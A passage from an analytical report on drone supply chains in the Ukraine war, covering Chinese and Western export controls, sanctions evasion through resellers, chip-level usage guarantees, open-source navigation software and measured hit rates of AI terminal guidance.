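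A government that wants to limit the number of drones by controlling magnets has to control who buys the magnets, since rationing the total supply would hurt other buyers first. That is difficult because magnets go into so many civilian products. Motors are easier to track, because a million drones need four million of them and a customs officer can at least tell a drone motor from a car part.

Optical fibre may be more vulnerable to a shortage than magnets. A typical fibre-guided drone carries about 20 km of it, so a million such drones would use 20 million km, or about 4 per cent of the roughly 500 million km the world produces each year. That is a far larger share than drones take of the world's magnets.

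### The controls of 2023

The first restriction came from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, which suspended direct sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. Buyers turned to resellers, and the price of DJI's Mavic 3 in Ukraine rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 by mid-2022.

The Chinese government followed with export restrictions in 2023. According to the Snake Island Institute, China first banned exports of larger long-range drones to Russia and Ukraine. From September it also required licences to export many drone engines, radios, infrared cameras and lasers to any country. By February 2024 Ukrainian manufacturers reported that Chinese flight controllers had become very hard to get and that some parts had tripled in price.

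Ukraine's recorded imports of drone components nevertheless rose nearly eightfold, from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024. Even if every price had tripled, the volume would have more than doubled. China supplied 88.9 per cent of these imports by value in the first five months of 2024. Ukraine also reportedly bought 60 per cent of the Mavic drones DJI made in 2023, although DJI had stopped selling to it directly in 2022.

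The customs figures leave out much of the trade. The 2024 total comes to less than $70 for each of two million drones, which is not enough to buy the parts of an FPV drone. The rest must have travelled under other customs codes or in parcels, and it probably grew too.

The rules formally treated Ukraine and Russia alike, but Chinese companies exported at least $67 million in parts and materials to already sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. About $14.5 million of that went to firms involved in making Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. The Snake Island Institute also cites a Reuters report that Chinese drone engines reached Russia labelled as cooling units. The controls evidently had some force if exporters needed false labels, but not enough to stop them.

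### The controls of September 2024

On 1 September 2024 China extended its restrictions to many more parts, including motors, frames, flight controllers, radio modules and cameras. In a Snake Island Institute survey of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China and seven complained of sanctions on customs and logistics, but 29 still imported Chinese components. The institute writes that the restrictions effectively cut Ukraine off, but its survey suggests a milder effect.

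The new rules hurt mainly because they limited shipments by parcel post, which small workshops relied on. Buyers turned to intermediaries in Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Oleksiy Babenko, head of the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone, estimated that using intermediaries raised prices by only 1 to 2 per cent and that the delays mattered more. The Chinese suppliers' own price increases were a bigger problem, and by mid-2025 they were asking at least double for many items, citing the cost and risk of getting licences.

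Some Ukrainian firms found suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe instead. China's share of recorded component imports fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, and most of the rest came from the European Union. These figures probably overstate the change, because European factories make few drone motors and some of the "European" imports may be Chinese goods resold by European dealers. But manufacturers did have non-Chinese alternatives for some parts, such as battery cells.

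Russian companies responded to the competition for parts by buying factories and production lines. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the plant. Babenko says a Chinese manufacturer offered him motors almost without a wait because its big Russian customer had bought production lines, moved them to Russia and stopped ordering. This made Russia less dependent on Chinese exports and left more motors for Ukraine to buy.

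These accounts come from two Ukrainian executives and do not prove that the Chinese government arranged the sales. A Russian firm with enough money might have bought a motor factory anyway, though China could presumably have stopped production lines from leaving for Russia if it had wanted to. Tollast sees a clear contrast between tighter controls on Ukraine and a growing flow of parts and assembly cooperation to Russia.

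Ukraine's total drone output did not fall. The deputy minister's figure of 200,000 FPV drones a month dates from about five months after the new rules began. Manufacturers might have built more without the rules, and they certainly paid more, but controls of this kind did not reduce either side's drone supply enough for soldiers to notice.

### The controls of November 2026

China's latest revision, announced on 19 October 2026, took effect on 18 November. *Announcement No. 49* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026) requires a licence for a brushless motor, the usual kind in drones, only if it runs at 48 volts or more, delivers at least 3 kilowatts, produces at least 3 kilowatts per kilogram of its weight, and turns at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. The electronic speed controllers that go with such motors also need a licence.

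These conditions describe the large, slow motors on agricultural drones and on the heavy "bomber" drones that both sides have derived from them. The motor of an FPV drone is smaller and spins several times faster, and its speed alone puts it outside the entry. The entry for carbon-fibre blades covers only blades much longer than those on FPV drones. The new entries also leave out frames and battery packs.

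The rules have more effect on Russia's long-range drones. They cover turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust and other drone engines above 16 kilowatts. That includes the engines in Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, according to Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026). Exporters also need a licence for certain radios, including those that let one station control more than ten drones. But the rules don't cover several Chinese parts found in Russian drones, including some antennas and the servos that move control surfaces.

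The broadest entry covers autopilots specially designed for drones, with no performance threshold. If Chinese customs officers classify hobby flight controllers as autopilots, the rules could affect FPV drones much more than the section on motors suggests.

Exporters must also declare the specifications of goods that come close to a threshold, even when the goods need no licence. Customs can hold a shipment while it checks the declaration. This gives Chinese officials some of the information about buyers that American officials lost when they loosened their own rules in August.

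China has also made some exports easier. Exporters of drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can cope with strong gusts still need official permission, but they can now get it by filing information before each shipment. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as saying it opposes the illegal use of drones for non-peaceful purposes and supports civilian trade. The ministry also cited its non-proliferation obligations and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements.

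Ukraine welcomed the change. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's commissioner for sanctions, called the rules "a start" and said his government had given China details of the components and their manufacturers. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) notes that the rules took effect on the day Putin arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Russia was getting nearly 90 per cent of its sanctioned critical technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

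The rules were less than three weeks old in early December 2026, too recent for reliable data on prices or deliveries. They apply to every destination, so any difference in how China treats Ukraine and Russia will appear in its licensing decisions. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) expects that Russia could get Chinese government approval for the parts it needs, while Ukraine would face delays, inspections and higher costs. Ukrainian buyers can still use dealers in Poland and the Czech Republic, but a dealer who wants a listed motor now has to name the end user.

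### What Ukrainian factories make

Ukraine has responded to the restrictions by making more parts at home. It began with frames because they are the simplest. Established makers of plastic and aluminium goods started producing them, but some drone firms say that Ukrainian frames cost more than Chinese ones and that the factories cannot make enough.

In 2023 nobody in Ukraine made small drone motors. Oleksiy Grebin, who ran a ventilation business, took one apart that year and thought it would be simple to copy. His company, Motor-G, needed seven months to build a prototype and a year and a half to reach mass production, which began in December 2024. By August 2025 it was making nearly 100,000 motors a month and was probably the largest producer in Europe. That is enough for about 25,000 FPV drones a month, or about 6 per cent of the 400,000 that Ukraine says it needs.

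Motor-G still depends on China for its magnets and some of its testing equipment, and it imports much of its copper wire and winding machinery. In 2024 Vyriy tried to build an FPV drone entirely from Ukrainian parts. It found Ukrainian versions of most parts but still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. The two companies now depend on imported magnets instead of imported motors. This helps somewhat, because a few tonnes of magnets are easier to stockpile or buy through a third country than hundreds of thousands of motors.

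Ukraine can assemble its own battery packs because it can buy cells from suppliers outside China. In 2022 it imported nearly all its packs, and many lost power suddenly in the cold. Local workshops have assembled packs since 2023, using Samsung cells from South Korea, Molicel cells from Taiwan and others. These packs cost between $90 and $130, about the same as foreign ones. No comparable price has been published for motors, but Ukrainian tax law favours Chinese ones. Finished drone components enter the country free of value-added tax and customs duty, while Motor-G pays both on the magnets and other materials it imports.

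Ukrainian firms still choose many of their components by price. About three-quarters of those surveyed said they would stop using Chinese components if competitive alternatives became available. Non-Chinese versions of the cheapest parts, such as transistors and connectors, cost several times as much, and Ukraine has no industry that could make these parts.

Russian missiles and long-range drones threaten Ukrainian production too. Motor-G keeps the location of its factory secret, and fear of air strikes has kept much of the industry in small workshops like Hasta's. Distributed manufacturing protects these firms from attack, but it has done little to reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers. Small workshops also find it harder to reach the volume and consistency that would make their parts cheap.

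### Whether China could stop drone production

Some officials and analysts think China could halt or disrupt drone production. Trent Emeneker, who led the Pentagon team that approves commercial drones for military use, told Forbes in 2025 that China could shut down the industry worldwide "for a year". CSIS argues that a single export restriction could disrupt both civilian and military production. The Snake Island Institute warns that a Chinese decision on export licences could undo Ukraine's achievements, though it was also arguing for allied investment in Ukrainian factories.

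A supply cut-off can work quickly. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and barred Chinese firms from supplying it. Skydio soon had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military. It was an easy target because it was a single named company that relied on a particular battery supplier and could not openly buy from smugglers.

In Ukraine, however, shortages have not lasted long enough to stop drone output from growing, though some production lines stopped for lack of cheap parts. After each restriction, hundreds of Ukrainian firms, supported by volunteers and foreign dealers, found other supply routes within months. Tollast concludes that Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's cheap mass use of drones in the near term, but he expects NATO countries to struggle to replace Chinese parts when shortages arise.

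The two views are compatible because Emeneker and CSIS describe what a determined China could do, whereas Ukraine has faced licensing rules that left many parts uncontrolled, that officials enforced unevenly, and that still allowed sales to third countries. China is not yet known to have tried to stop all exports of drone motors, battery cells and magnets to a country at war.

A Chinese attempt to cut off supply would probably work better against motors than against magnets. If 0.1 per cent of China's magnet output, or 300 tonnes, leaked out, it would be enough for 5 million to 15 million drones. Motors come from a limited number of factories that Chinese officials can inspect. A country that lost access to them would have to build its own industry, as Motor-G did from scratch in a year and a half. Money and experienced engineers might speed this up, so Emeneker's estimate of a year seems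 reasonable for a country that already has some industry. An armed group with no industry would go without motors for much longer, unless it could buy them from someone else's stock.

China will decide whether that ever happens, and its record suggests that non-proliferation is only one of its aims. It imposed both the sanctions on Skydio and the licences for magnets during disputes with the United States. When China tightened its controls on drone exports to the United States in August 2026, requiring strict case-by-case reviews, the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, according to Xinhua. *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that the ministry also mentioned American bans on some foreign robots and the blacklisting of more than 40 Chinese companies. The United States is an unlikely source of drones for militias, so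 the reviews seem more like bargaining than an effort to keep weapons from spreading.

Washington has also used export controls for its own purposes, and China's controls sometimes make other countries safer. The engine controls of November 2026 may make it harder for Russia to build jet-powered Shaheds, whatever China's reasons for introducing them. But a government that wanted to keep FPV motors from an armed group would have to persuade China to add them to its list, enforce the rule against its own exporters and keep enforcing it when relations soured. China's 2026 revision set the motor threshold at a level that FPV drones would not meet.

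## Onboard chips, cameras and navigation receivers under sanctions

Chinese factories make most drone motors, but American, European and Japanese companies supply much of the electronics that lets a drone steer itself. Their governments sharply tightened export controls and sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia has greatly expanded its drone production since then. Russia is the best case for judging sanctions on electronics, although it has far more money and trading partners than any militia.

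### A computer, a camera and a way to navigate

A pilot can fly an FPV drone with a cheap camera, a radio and a flight controller. Software that takes over from the pilot also needs a computer that can run a vision model, a program trained to find objects in images. The computer has to be on the drone, because jamming the radio link also cuts the drone off from any distant server. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, run these programs fastest, though other processors can run them too.

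The best-known product of this kind is Jetson, a family of small modules from the American company Nvidia. According to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026), Nvidia has called the modules consumer-grade and said it sells them to students, developers and start-ups. Tollast reports that some Russian FPV drones instead use a cheaper Chinese single-board computer to keep flying through jamming. Such drones were still a small minority in late 2025, which Tollast attributes to the difficulty of training the software, not a shortage of chips.

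A drone can use an ordinary camera by day. Japan's Sony makes image sensors for drones, as do Chinese firms, and a consultant told Tollast that a camera with no Chinese parts costs several times as much as a Chinese one. At night the drone needs a thermal camera, which detects heat. Its lens is often made of the element germanium, which lets through infrared light that ordinary glass blocks.

Thermal cameras are less of a consumer product, though hunters, firefighters and building inspectors buy them. Oko Camera, a Ukrainian firm that makes them for drones, uses only European sensors. Its founder told The Kyiv Independent that before 2023 he could order germanium on the Chinese website Alibaba and receive it in Kyiv two weeks later. China then began to control germanium exports. South Korean makers of infrared sensors also depend on Chinese germanium, and the US military's supply agency is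 funding work on lenses that need less of it.

The third component is navigation that survives jamming. Satellite signals are so faint at ground level that a jammer can drown them out, and a more sophisticated attacker can imitate them to send the drone off course. Some satellite receivers have built-in defences against both. Surveyors and farmers also buy precise receivers, because interference disrupts civilian work too. A drone can instead estimate its position from motion sensors or by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground, though the comparison again requires an onboard computer.

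### Russia's copies of the Shahed

Russia's main long-range attack drone began as an Iranian design, the Shahed-136, which reportedly flies more than 2,000 km with a warhead of up to 90 kg. The first ones reached Russia by August 2022, according to CSIS. Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran* puts the deal at $1.7 billion and reports that Iran sent hundreds of disassembled drones for Russians to assemble in early 2023. By July 2023, wreckage in Ukraine differed enough from earlier Shaheds that investigators concluded Russia was building its own version, the Geran-2.

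The main factory is at Alabuga, also called Yelabuga. FlightGlobal, citing a study of satellite images, reports that the site grew from two buildings in 2021 to 116. A second manufacturer, Kupol, makes a similar drone called the Garpiya with Chinese engines. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help*, citing documents that Reuters obtained, says that Kupol made 2,000 in 2024 and expected to make more than 6,000 in 2025. In August 2026 Russia reportedly planned to build 11,000 strike drones of all types in a single month (TechRadar, 2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes about 3,000 a month are newer jet-powered models. Ukraine has an interest in raising the alarm, but the satellite images and the Kupol documents also indicate that production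 is growing.

Russia localized the airframes and assembly much faster than the electronics. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American research group that studies weapons programmes, found that Alabuga had to import the vast majority of the electronic components for its navigation and anti-jamming modules.

The drones also became more capable. Early Shaheds flew to a fixed point and could not follow a moving target. Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson module in the remains of a Shahed shot down in June 2025. Straight Arrow News describes a recovered drone with an AI computer, a good camera, a radio link that let operators steer it from Russia, and an Iranian-made anti-jamming unit.

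### Whose parts are in the wreckage

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons. In January 2026 CSIS analysed the 705 drone processors, memory units and sensors in it that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Swiss companies supplied more than a fifth of the processors. China's share of all 705 parts was below 9 per cent.

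CSIS counted every processor that could in theory run AI software, and most are probably ordinary chips used for something else. The lawyer Mitch Jackson searched the whole database in November 2026, when it held 6,377 records, and found only nine for Nvidia. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) lists them across six kinds of drone and one cruise missile. The records catalogue parts by weapon, so they do not show how many drones carry an Nvidia computer.

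One of the drones on Jackson's list is the V2U, which CSIS considers probably the first fully autonomous weapon Russia has used in combat. Ukrainian technicians found an Nvidia Jetson computer inside intercepted V2Us but none of the radio equipment a pilot would need. The drone that killed three people at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station also had an Nvidia computer. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the computer is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. The Insider reports that operators had picked the petrol station and that the software chose its target only on the final stretch. The drone then failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. This use of the software is closer to terminal guidance than to a drone searching an area on its own.

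### How investigators trace a part

Conflict Armament Research, a British organization, sends investigators to war zones to document weapons. They photograph a part and its markings and ask the manufacturer who bought it. The manufacturer usually names a distributor, and the investigators ask the distributor the same question, continuing until the records run out or somebody refuses to answer.

In late 2024 Conflict Armament Research examined two satellite navigation receivers from drones that Myanmar's military had flown in Karenni State, in the east of the country. *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* identifies them as European modules with protection against jamming and false signals. The military had fitted them to multirotor drones that drop mortar rounds and locally made bombs. The EU has had an arms embargo on Myanmar since 1996 and also bans dual-use exports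 to the military. A company on the China-Myanmar border had signed a commitment that the receivers would not be used for military purposes, but it passed them on within weeks.

Signed promises of this kind are a standard part of export licensing. This one failed because the exporter had no practical way to check it, and because a company in a border town can risk losing one European supplier. The trace did, however, identify a buyer that other suppliers can refuse.

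Tracing can also connect wars that seem separate. Mizzima's *Suspicious link found between Iranian drone motor and distributor* (2026) describes a motor from an Iranian-made drone recovered near the Iraq-Syria border. The motor was part of a larger shipment sent from Japan to a Hong Kong distributor in July 2020, and investigators linked that supply chain to a broker that also supplies Myanmar's air force.

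The method works less well for parts sold through shops, because a retailer may keep no record of who bought which unit. It is also slow compared with how quickly front companies are replaced.

### The resale routes into Russia

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. Selling a Jetson to a dealer in a third country is much easier, because Washington controls powerful AI accelerators but not hardware that only runs a model locally (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*).

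In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published an analysis of customs records since the invasion. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that more than 300 companies had supplied Russian buyers with Nvidia products, including companies in China, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Most made only one sale. One company registered in Finland had shipped chips to a sanctioned company in St Petersburg, and its chief executive now faces a criminal charge.

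Nearly 80 of the sellers have appeared on American or EU sanctions lists, according to TechSpot, but blacklisting has little effect on a company set up for a single shipment.

Yle's total covers all Nvidia products, not just modules for drones, and it probably misses Nvidia chips inside other companies' computers. In 2024 an Indian pharmaceutical firm sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers worth about $300 million, most of them with Nvidia's data-centre chips. Indian law allowed the sale. Customs data can also mislead. Russian figures for 2024 showed imports of Intel processors down by 95 per cent, yet one Russian computer maker said it had bought 30 per cent more processors than the year before.

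Trade statistics show the route more clearly than the amount. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, finds that direct EU exports of embargoed goods fell sharply and immediately, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea sold Russia more of the same kinds of goods. China makes only a small share of the AI-related parts in Russian drones, but the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, puts its share of Russia's reported imports of the most critical items at about three-quarters. Most of the trade would have to find another route if Beijing enforced the Western rules, which it has no obligation to do.

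### Price, delay, quality and output

Sanctions have clearly raised prices. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300 per cent on these items, or four times the normal price. The premium across all suppliers was considerably lower. A study of machinery by Bank of Finland economists Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola found a markup of nearly 90 per cent on sanctioned goods from China, as reported by Ma (2025) in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. RBC-Ukraine reports from the same study that by 2024 Chinese ball bearings cost Russia 76 per cent more, while the volume fell by 13 per cent.

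A price increase matters more for cheap weapons than for expensive ones. Suppose an onboard computer normally costs $250 and Russia pays four times as much. The extra $750 would more than double the cost of an FPV drone like those DragoDrones builds for $300 to $600, but would add only 2.5 per cent to the cost of a long-range drone at an assumed $30,000. This may be one reason why most of the weapons on Jackson's list are larger than an FPV drone.

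KSE Institute reports that the value of critical items imported fell by more than half for an extended period. Since prices were rising, the number of items must have fallen even further. If spending halves while prices rise by half, for example, a buyer gets only a third as many goods.

Manufacturing dates on recovered parts roughly indicate how long the parts took to reach the battlefield. Ukrainian investigators dated the Jetson in the cruise missile to March 2025 and had the wreckage by mid-August 2026, so the module went from factory to battlefield in at most 17 months, including its time in a Russian warehouse. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a Shahed-type drone from 2026 with Western parts made as late as 2025. Russia was evidently not relying on prewar stocks.

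The same comparison found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the simpler Western components used in a drone from February 2025. In April 2026 Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that a new sample of Shaheds contained no chips from the Dutch company NXP. He was only cautiously optimistic, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Supplies of drone components to Russia being cut off* (2026), and the drones still contained American, Swiss and Japanese parts. Two months earlier, Vindobona's *High-tech from Styria in Russian Drones* (2026) had reported components from at least 19 European companies in the Geran-2. Some substitutes may be worse than the originals, but the drones improved overall.

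Russia's output of Shahed drones rose, so sanctions did not prevent mass production. They may have kept output lower than it would otherwise have been, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues that Russia could not maintain its pace without Chinese components (Ukrinform, *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*).

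Sanctions may limit the number of autonomous drones more than the total number of drones. At 11,000 strike drones a month, Russia would need 132,000 onboard computers a year to put one in each. At the assumed $1,000 each, they would cost $132 million, more than the value of all the Nvidia products Yle found in nearly five years of records. Smuggled modules can equip some Russian drones, but equipping all of them would require much more smuggling or cheaper Chinese boards.

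### Chips that enforce rules on their own use

Since resellers get around controls on sales, some researchers want to build the control into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a second "guarantee" processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block work that broke agreed rules.

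Governments would first have to agree on a design that rivals trusted. An international body would then watch the factories and keep a register of chip plants, relevant chips and data centres. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a corrupt factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into its output, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is:

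1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

If 100 devices are compromised, the chance of detection is only about 10 per cent. That is acceptable for data centres, because an organization needs a great many chips to train a powerful model in secret, but it is a poor safeguard against a workshop that needs 100 modules for 100 drones.

Cost is another difficulty. Aarne and Petrie treat extra costs of 5 to 10 per cent as tolerable. That leaves $1,500 to $3,000 for the second processor and its protective case on a $30,000 data-centre chip, but only $12.50 to $25 on a $250 module. The owner of a small module can also take it apart in private, whereas a data centre is a large building that inspectors can visit.

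Even a tamper-proof module would need a workable rule for identifying weapons use. The calculations that keep a filming drone pointed at a cyclist are much the same as those that steer an attack drone into a vehicle, so the chip could not distinguish them. A chip could instead require a regularly renewed licence. But a one-way drone needs its computer for only minutes or hours, so a week-long licence would not expire before the attack. A much shorter licence would have to be renewed in flight, and jamming would block renewal for lawful users too.

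Aarne and Petrie aim the scheme at the most powerful chips, not at such modules, and expect that consumer GPUs could probably be exempt. An autonomous drone needs only a small amount of computing power, and they accept that malicious users would still get small amounts.

As a simpler measure, Nvidia could refuse to activate a module until its buyer had registered the serial number under a real name. This would prevent little, because resellers would register false names or activate modules before shipping them. But it might help investigators, since each module found in a wreck would lead to a particular account and date, which is more than many traces now provide. Students and small firms would bear most of the inconvenience, and buyers could avoid registration by choosing a Chinese board.

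### Testing the three components as chokepoints

| Test | Onboard computer | Thermal camera | Anti-jamming receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the weapon need it? | Only if software guides it | Only at night or in poor visibility | Only if it relies on satellite signals where the enemy jams them |
| Do few suppliers make it? | Few make the fastest modules, many make slower boards | Few make good detectors; China makes most germanium lenses | Several, including firms in Europe and Iran |
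| Is it hard to replace? | Not for simple tracking | Yes, for seeing heat | Partly: cameras, motion sensors or fibre-optic control can stand in |
| Can a control reach it? | Poorly: it is a small, general-purpose product | Fairly well: it is a recognizable product with fewer civilian buyers | Partly: it is recognizable, but its civilian uses are credible |

Controls work least well on the onboard computer, although it is the component that makes a drone autonomous. Restricting Nvidia's Jetson boards might prevent an armed group from running the most capable vision software, but the group would still have access to slower boards that can follow a target the pilot has chosen.

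Restricting anti-jamming receivers would push drone builders towards navigating with cameras that recognize the ground below, which require onboard computers. CSIS describes V2U drones that already fly without satellite navigation. Restricting the receivers alone may therefore encourage the autonomous drones that governments worry about most. It could still help against a force such as Myanmar's, which modified multirotor drones and may lack the engineers to change how they navigate.

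Thermal cameras come closest to being a chokepoint. The United States still strictly controls drones that carry certain thermal cameras, and China controls the germanium used in many of their lenses. But Chinese companies also sell thermal cameras, at prices that Ukrainian and Western makers struggle to match. A control would hold only if both governments restricted the same buyers, and even then an armed group without thermal cameras could attack by day.

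## Open software for navigation and targeting

Much of the software that runs on a drone's onboard computer is free, and anyone can download it without a licence. Volunteers, universities and companies published it mostly for racing, surveying and filming. How much it helps someone build a weapon depends on how much work remains after the download and who can do that work.

### What a download supplies

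Flight-control software reads the drone's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts each motor to hold the aircraft steady or turn it as the pilot directs. Betaflight, which hobbyists developed for small multirotor drones, is a well-known example. An autopilot such as ArduPilot can also fly the drone along a series of points that the operator marks on a map in a ground-control program.

Vision software does two jobs. Detection finds objects in an image and labels them, for instance as a car or a person. Tracking follows one patch of the image from frame to frame, without having to identify what the patch shows. Tracking is enough for a drone that only has to finish an attack on a target its pilot has picked. A drone that picks its own target needs detection, which is much harder to do reliably in war.

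Armies already use these programs. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian makers of attack drones widely use Betaflight, and that ROS, a popular set of open programs for robots, now has a military offshoot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes engineers building on open vision models because it is quick and cheap. One of the firms it covers, ZIR System, is using ArduPilot to develop a drone that could search an area and attack without radio contact.

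There is less evidence on armed groups. Righetti and Boulanin write that the Islamic State and others have combined commercial drones with open ground-control software for almost a decade, partly to get around no-fly zones. They cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022. Ground-control software plans flights and does not recognize targets, so these cases show that armed groups will use free software but provide little evidence about whether they can make a drone aim itself.

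### What remains after the download

Public vision models are trained mostly on ordinary photographs, in which a vehicle is large, well lit and seen from the side. A drone's camera may show the same vehicle from above, covered by a net and only a few dozen pixels in size. Engineers therefore have to retrain the model on suitable images, fit the software to a particular aircraft and test it in conditions like those at the front.

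Training data can quickly lose its value. In 2022 a Ukrainian volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined the defence ministry, trained models on footage from roadside cameras to spot Russian columns. The footage became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and no longer used those roads. The team had to start again with drone video, in which height, angle and picture quality all varied. It also built a separate set of test images, including camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets, to measure how often a model was wrong.

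ZIR told CSIS that fitting its guidance kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because each type needs manual adjustment. Testing under jamming is harder to arrange outside a war. Most countries forbid private individuals to jam radio signals, and anyone with a receiver can detect a jammer. Units at the front can test under the Russian or Ukrainian jamming already there.

The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics shows how much effort the work takes a competent team. Its co-founder, Nazar Bigun, had led software engineers at a German start-up. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), the company spent much of 2024 testing a prototype, with money from the Ukrainian government and venture capital firms. Its early modules could steer a drone for the last 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the fifth version could do so for the last 2,000.

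However, that work has to be done only once. Another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells a camera and small computer with the software loaded for about $50 to $100, and soldiers can learn to use such systems in a day or less. An armed group is probably more likely to buy, steal or capture a finished module than to repeat NORDA's work from a free download. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software partly for this reason. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks but needs far longer to reproduce encrypted software.

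### Why jamming favours terminal guidance

A pilot's radio signal weakens with distance, so it is faint by the time the drone nears its target, where the defender's jamming is strongest. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can also block the signal, especially as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose control just before impact.

Software can take over when jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cross 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If the pilot selects the target from outside the jammer's range, the software has to steer only for those seconds, a far smaller task than flying a whole mission.

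*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* describes an attack of this kind at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Jamming had defeated two ordinary drones sent to attack a warehouse that Russian drone operators were thought to be using. Another crew then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The two crew members agreed on the building, and the pilot flipped a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

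Russia has the same problem, because Ukraine also jams signals. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist cited in The Strategist, new versions of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones recognize targets and guide themselves on the final approach. Some earlier Russian systems may have been less capable than their reputation suggested. In early 2024, Western experts doubted whether the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, could reliably recognize objects, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

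Fibre-optic control also defeats jamming, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia developed it partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The two methods are partial substitutes, so a government that managed to restrict optical fibre would give drone builders another reason to invest in onboard guidance.

### Hit rates and who measured them

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which concluded that AI guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the finding as a "three- or four-fold" improvement. Other figures come from the Bumblebee's sales pamphlet, quoted by DroneXL (2026); a frontline trial of The Fourth Law's module, reported by Le Monde and summarized by RBC-Ukraine; and an unnamed Ukrainian official cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

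| Who supplied the figure | Piloted drones | Drones with AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and makers, to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Frontline operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for very skilled pilots | No figure |
| Unnamed official, via GZERO Media | 30–50% in 2024 | No figure |
| Bumblebee sales pamphlet, via DroneXL | No figure | Over 70% direct hits |
| Frontline trial, via RBC-Ukraine | No figure | First 10 launches all hit |

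All of these numbers come from people who make, buy or use the drones, and none of them comes from a controlled comparison. The trial is also very small. A system that hits three times out of four would get ten hits in a row in about one of every 18 such trials.

The estimated gain from AI guidance depends even more on the choice of baseline. It looks at least threefold against the 10 to 20 per cent in CSIS's summary, but closer to twofold against a skilled pilot's 30 to 50 per cent. The rates being compared may also count different things. If 100 drones take off, 60 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 45 of those hit, the maker can truthfully report a 75 per cent success rate, while the unit that launched the drones sees 45 per cent.

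Technicians who work with these weapons are more cautious about them than the makers are. Several told The New York Times that AI-guided drones tend to be brittle, limited in function and less accurate than drones under skilled human control. This can be consistent with the CSIS assessment, because guidance helps most when the pilot is a beginner or the link fails, and a good pilot with a clear signal may gain nothing from it.

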